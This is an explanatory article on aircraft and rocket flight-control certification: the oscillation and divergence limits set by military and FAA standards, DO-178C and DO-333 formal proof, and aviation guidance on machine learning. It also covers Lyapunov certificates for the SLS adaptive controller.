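In *Assessment of aircraft flight controllers using nonlinear robustness analysis techniques*, Seiler, Balas and Packard say that engineers usually justify a control law by linearising the aircraft at many steady flight conditions, checking the margins at each, and then running nonlinear simulations to add confidence and look for effects such as limit cycles. They consider this process well suited to current aircraft, but slow and dependent on many skilled engineers. They propose adding Lyapunov analysis to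 fill the gap between the linear checks and the simulations.

### How much oscillation the rules allow

MIL-F-9490D allows an aircraft to keep oscillating slightly instead of settling exactly. In steady flight, the control system may leave an oscillation of up to 0.04 g vertically and 0.02 g sideways, measured from peak to peak at any seat. Where the pilot needs precise control, the aircraft may roll or yaw back and forth through 0.6°. The standard's definition of gain margin includes this allowance, so a loop counts as unstable only when it oscillates by more than the permitted amount.

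At one cycle per second, the vertical limit allows a movement of about 5 millimetres each way. At a tenth of a cycle per second, it allows half a metre. The limits are close to what people can feel, but the drafters had little or no data for the angular one. They doubled the figure in the previous edition and noted that crews of the AWACS radar aircraft had not complained about 0.7° of roll.

The successor specification, *MIL-DTL-9490E*, requires autopilot motions to have a damping ratio of at least 0.3, so each swing is at most about 37 per cent as large as the previous one in the opposite direction. The requirement applies only to disturbances about ten times larger than the permitted oscillation. For altitude hold, any remaining oscillation must have a period of at least 20 seconds.

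Together these rules effectively require ultimate boundedness, so the rounded loop would pass if its band of ±0.5 were within the limit. A computer-checked proof that leaves out a small ball around the target also fits the requirement well, if no motion inside the inner set can shake the aircraft by more than the limit. The proof would have to bound both accelerations and positions, because a small, fast oscillation can be harder on the crew than a large, slow one.

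### How much instability the rules allow

Many aircraft have a slow spiral instability. If a gust tips one wing down and nobody corrects it, the bank steepens and the turn tightens. The U.S. military's *Flying Qualities of Piloted Airplanes* (1980), or MIL-F-8785C, sets a minimum time for the bank angle to double.

| Phase of flight | Level 1 (fully adequate) | Level 2 (more work for the pilot) | Level 3 (still safely controllable) |
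|---|---|---|---|
| Combat and other rapid manoeuvres, take-off and landing | 12 s | 8 s | 4 s |
| Climb, cruise and other gentle flight | 20 s | 8 s | 4 s |

An aircraft that just meets the 20-second limit has an eigenvalue of +0.035 per second. If uncorrected, a 5° bank would grow to 40° in a minute. The aircraft earns the best rating even though wings-level flight is an unstable equilibrium.

The Level 1 limit is looser for landing than for cruise because a pilot who is landing already has both hands on the controls and corrects the bank without thinking about it. In landing-approach trials, pilots hardly noticed a bank angle that doubled in 9.6 seconds. They noticed one that doubled in 6.4 seconds but did not rate the aircraft lower for it.

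MIL-F-8785C also permits a slow divergence in speed and pitch at Level 3, subject to approval, if it takes at least 6 seconds to double. The previous edition had banned such divergence, but a designer who obtained an exception then faced no limit. The drafters drew on simulator and flight trials in which pilots' ratings changed little until the doubling time fell below 6 seconds and then became much worse. They warned that the trials took place under research conditions, and that two poor qualities that are each safe alone can together make an aircraft unflyable.

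A slower divergence is not always safer, because early warning matters as well as time to react. In one study of a supersonic airliner, a damper slowed the divergence of a very unstable design, but pilots still found the design unacceptable and called its behaviour insidious.

US civil rules make similar allowances but give no numbers. A phugoid is the slow exchange of height and speed that follows a disturbance in pitch, and it can take minutes to settle. *Along for the Ride*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, notes that the rules for small aircraft never required the phugoid to be stable, only mild enough not to burden the pilot or endanger the aircraft.

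The current version, eCFR's *§ 23.2145 Stability*, extends this to every kind of divergence in pitch and speed, none of which may be "so unstable as to increase the pilot's workload or otherwise endanger the airplane". Aircraft not certified for aerobatics must also be stable in two faster motions, the short-period oscillation in pitch and the Dutch roll, in which the aircraft yaws and rolls from side to side. The wording comes from an amendment published in December 2016, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 23.2145 Stability* (2016).

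For large aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration's *§ 25.177 Static lateral-directional stability* (2014) allows a low wing to drop further at speeds above the normal maximum, if the divergence is gradual and easy for the pilot to recognise and control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.181 Dynamic stability* requires heavy damping of the short-period oscillation and some damping of the Dutch roll. For the largest class of helicopters, *§ 29.181 Dynamic stability* requires only that short-period oscillations be damped.

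All these allowances assume that a pilot will notice the drift and correct it. They describe the aircraft and its control system with the pilot's hands off, and the pilot's corrections make the full loop stable. If a learned controller replaces the pilot, nobody is left to correct the drift, and a bank that doubles every 20 seconds would end in a dive. An engineer then can't cite the spiral limit to excuse a slow divergence in the controller's own loop, though under that limit the aircraft itself still need not be stable.

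### Which texts are in force

| Text | What it covers here | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-F-9490D | Margins, residual oscillation | Inactive, replaced by MIL-DTL-9490E |
| AS94900A | Margins for military aircraft | Active since 2018 |
| MIL-F-8785C | Spiral and pitch divergence | Historical, used as a design reference |
| § 23.2145 | Small civil aircraft | In force |
| § 25.181 | Large civil aircraft | In force |
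| § 29.181 | Large helicopters | In force |

*Vehicle Management Systems* (AS94900A, 2018), from the industry body SAE International, still contains a table of required gain and phase margins. GlobalSpec's *Dynamic Stability Guidelines* describes MIL-F-8785C as no longer required for military aircraft but still a good reference for designers.

The Department of Defense's *Flying Qualities of Piloted Aircraft* (1997) cancelled the successor standard, MIL-STD-1797A, and kept its contents as a handbook that nobody could cite as a requirement. The record of the U.S. military's *Flying Qualities of Piloted Aircraft* (1997) shows that a new standard, MIL-STD-1797, replaced the handbook in 2004.

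### Proof in software standards

Civil aviation authorities judge flight software mainly against DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA. It grades software by how much harm a failure could do. For the most critical grade, engineers must trace every requirement to code and to tests, and show that the tests exercise the code's structure down to the individual conditions in each decision.

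These checks compare the code with its requirements, but they do not show that the requirements would stabilise the machine. The clipped controller needs only two comparisons, and test inputs of −1, 0 and 1 exercise every branch. Suppose the requirement had instead been u = −0.5x, limited to ±1. A program that met this requirement would pass every test with inputs of −3, 0 and 3, but the loop ẋ = x + u would diverge from every start except zero. Engineers should find that mistake in the system-level analysis, when they work out margins and run simulations before writing the software requirements.

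The supplement DO-333 explains how a team can use mathematical proof as evidence about software. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the team must justify every assumption. A proof can then replace many reviews and some tests, especially tests of small units of code against their detailed requirements. It can also replace measuring structural coverage, if the team shows by other means that the requirements are complete and the code contains nothing unintended. It can't replace all testing on the real computer, because a proof about code doesn't cover a faulty processor or a badly connected sensor.

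A Lyapunov function can provide such a proof for the numbers a controller stores. Suppose a program keeps one number z and at each step replaces it with 0.5z + y, where y is a reading between −1 and 1. If z is within ±2.1 before the step, it is within ±2.05 afterwards. The range ±2.1 is therefore an invariant set, with 0.05 to spare for rounding errors. A tool can write this range into the code as an annotation, and a checker can prove that each pass through the program keeps z within it. This shows that z will never overflow, but not how the machine under control will behave.

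In *Verifiable Control System Development for Gas Turbine Engines*, Pakmehr, Wang and colleagues (2013) carried an invariant set for a small turbofan's controller from the design diagram into the code. The controller stores 11 numbers, and the invariant set is an ellipsoid, a sublevel set of a quadratic Lyapunov function. An extended code generator produces C code annotated with the ellipsoid, and a program checker then examines that code.

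The controller's gains change with the speed of the engine, so a single matrix cannot describe it. Pakmehr and colleagues enclosed all the matrices for speeds from 85 to 106 per cent between four corner matrices. If one quadratic function is a Lyapunov function for all four corners, it is also one for every mixture of them, even while the gains are changing. They checked the enclosure by plotting the 30 entries that vary. The plots are persuasive, but a proof would need a calculated bound.

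They also had to change the controller. They removed a delay of one time step in the feedback, which their solver could not handle, and rewrote parts of the design that their tools did not support. Simulations suggested that performance barely changed, but the proof covers the altered controller, so an engine maker who wanted to rely on it would have to fly that version.

The earlier edition of the standard already required developers to trace tests to requirements and measure coverage. Pakmehr and colleagues understate this when they write that software verification at the time consisted mainly of running a program long enough to see that it worked. Their criticism is fairer if it concerns stability, which neither edition requires the programmer to prove.

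### Guidance for machine learning

DO-178C fits neural networks badly. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Structural coverage also means little when the program performs the same multiplications for every input, because one test can execute nearly every line of code, even for a network with a million weights.

In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative it calls learning assurance. The applicant defines the conditions in which the network will operate and shows that the training and test data cover them. In service, the system must monitor whether its inputs are still within those conditions. EASA published its first proposal for formal rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

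EASA also asks for evidence that a trained model is stable, but unlike control engineers, it uses "stable" to mean that small changes in the model's input cause only small changes in its output. The controller u = −0.5x has this property, but the system ẋ = x + u still diverges under it. The controller u = −2,000x is extremely sensitive to its input, but it stabilises the same system if the actuator is fast enough. An applicant could therefore meet the stability objective for the network and still have to prove or test the closed loop's stability under the ordinary aircraft rules.

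In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. It proposes to start with systems that have stopped learning, in low-risk uses, and to extend approval as experience grows. The roadmap sets no stability criterion, so a learned flight controller would still have to meet rules such as § 25.181.

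SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for systems that finish training before they enter service. It is a process standard, like DO-178C, and deals with how a team specifies the operating conditions, manages its data and verifies the trained model. The system-level analysis still covers whether an aircraft settles under that model's commands.

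The European space standards body ECSS published a machine-learning handbook in 2024, which contains advice but no requirements. InnoCube's Safety Cage followed the handbook's advice on run-time protection.

None of these bodies requires a Lyapunov certificate. They put most weight on coverage of the operating conditions and on monitoring, which is sensible for a network that recognises runways in camera images. A network inside a fast feedback loop needs further evidence, because the loop can slowly diverge while every input is still within the trained range. A monitor that checks only the inputs would not raise the alarm until the state had left that range, which may be too late to recover.

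### The Space Launch System

NASA has accepted an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, a rocket that carries people. The rocket steers with a conventional controller whose gains follow a fixed schedule. Adaptive augmenting control, added to this controller, multiplies its command by a single factor, normally 1.

The factor rises when the rocket strays from the motion that a reference model predicts. It falls when a filter detects oscillation at frequencies where the loop might become unstable, much as in the X-15's MH-96. A third term, which the MH-96 lacked, steadily pulls the factor back to its normal value of 1. The factor stays within fixed limits of about one half and two.

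Those limits make ordinary analysis useful. If the conventional loop has 6 decibels of gain margin, halving or doubling its gain leaves it at worst on the edge of instability. But the adaptation then uses up a margin meant for other errors. In the clipped loop, halving the command gives ẋ = 0 near x = 0, so the state neither grows nor shrinks. If the actuator is also 10 per cent weaker than modelled, the loop becomes ẋ = 0.1x and diverges. Engineers therefore also need the adaptation to lower the gain only when high gain is the problem.

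NASA combined several kinds of evidence. Engineers calculated conventional margins for the underlying controller and simulated many launches with varied winds, masses and faults. In 2013 they also flew the algorithm on an F/A-18 whose control system made it pitch like the much slower rocket. On the aircraft they could create conditions too risky for a launch, including a loop deliberately made unstable to see whether the adaptation recovered it.

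NASA's case rested on this combination and on the limited factor, rather than on a Lyapunov certificate for the whole rocket. A certificate could have shown stability while the gain is changing, which margins at each fixed gain do not prove. This is easy to show for the clipped loop near zero. With V = x² and a factor k, the rate is V̇ = 2x²(1 − 2k), so V falls however k varies, provided k stays above one half by some fixed amount. A flexible rocket with sloshing fuel has far more state variables, and one quadratic function may not work for every gain.

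The rocket first flew in November 2022. The adaptation is designed to do very little unless something goes wrong, so a normal launch is good evidence that it does no harm but weak evidence that it would save a failing rocket.

Stephen Jacklin of NASA's Ames Research Center argued in 2008 that adaptive flight software had no agreed route to certification, no general way to show that a learning algorithm is stable and converges, and no accepted measure of performance outside normal conditions. Seiler and colleagues point out that current practice assumes engineers can linearise a fixed control law at each flight condition. An adaptive law keeps changing, so the result of one check may not apply a second later.

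The designers of the Space Launch System got around these gaps without closing them. They left so little to the adaptation that the older methods still covered most of the risk, and NASA was both the developer and the authority that approved the flight. Jacklin was concerned with software in civil airspace, where developers have to convince an independent regulator. The approach also depends on a good conventional controller to adjust. A network that issues the whole command has no factor to limit, so its designers would have to bound the command itself or supply a backup that can take over.
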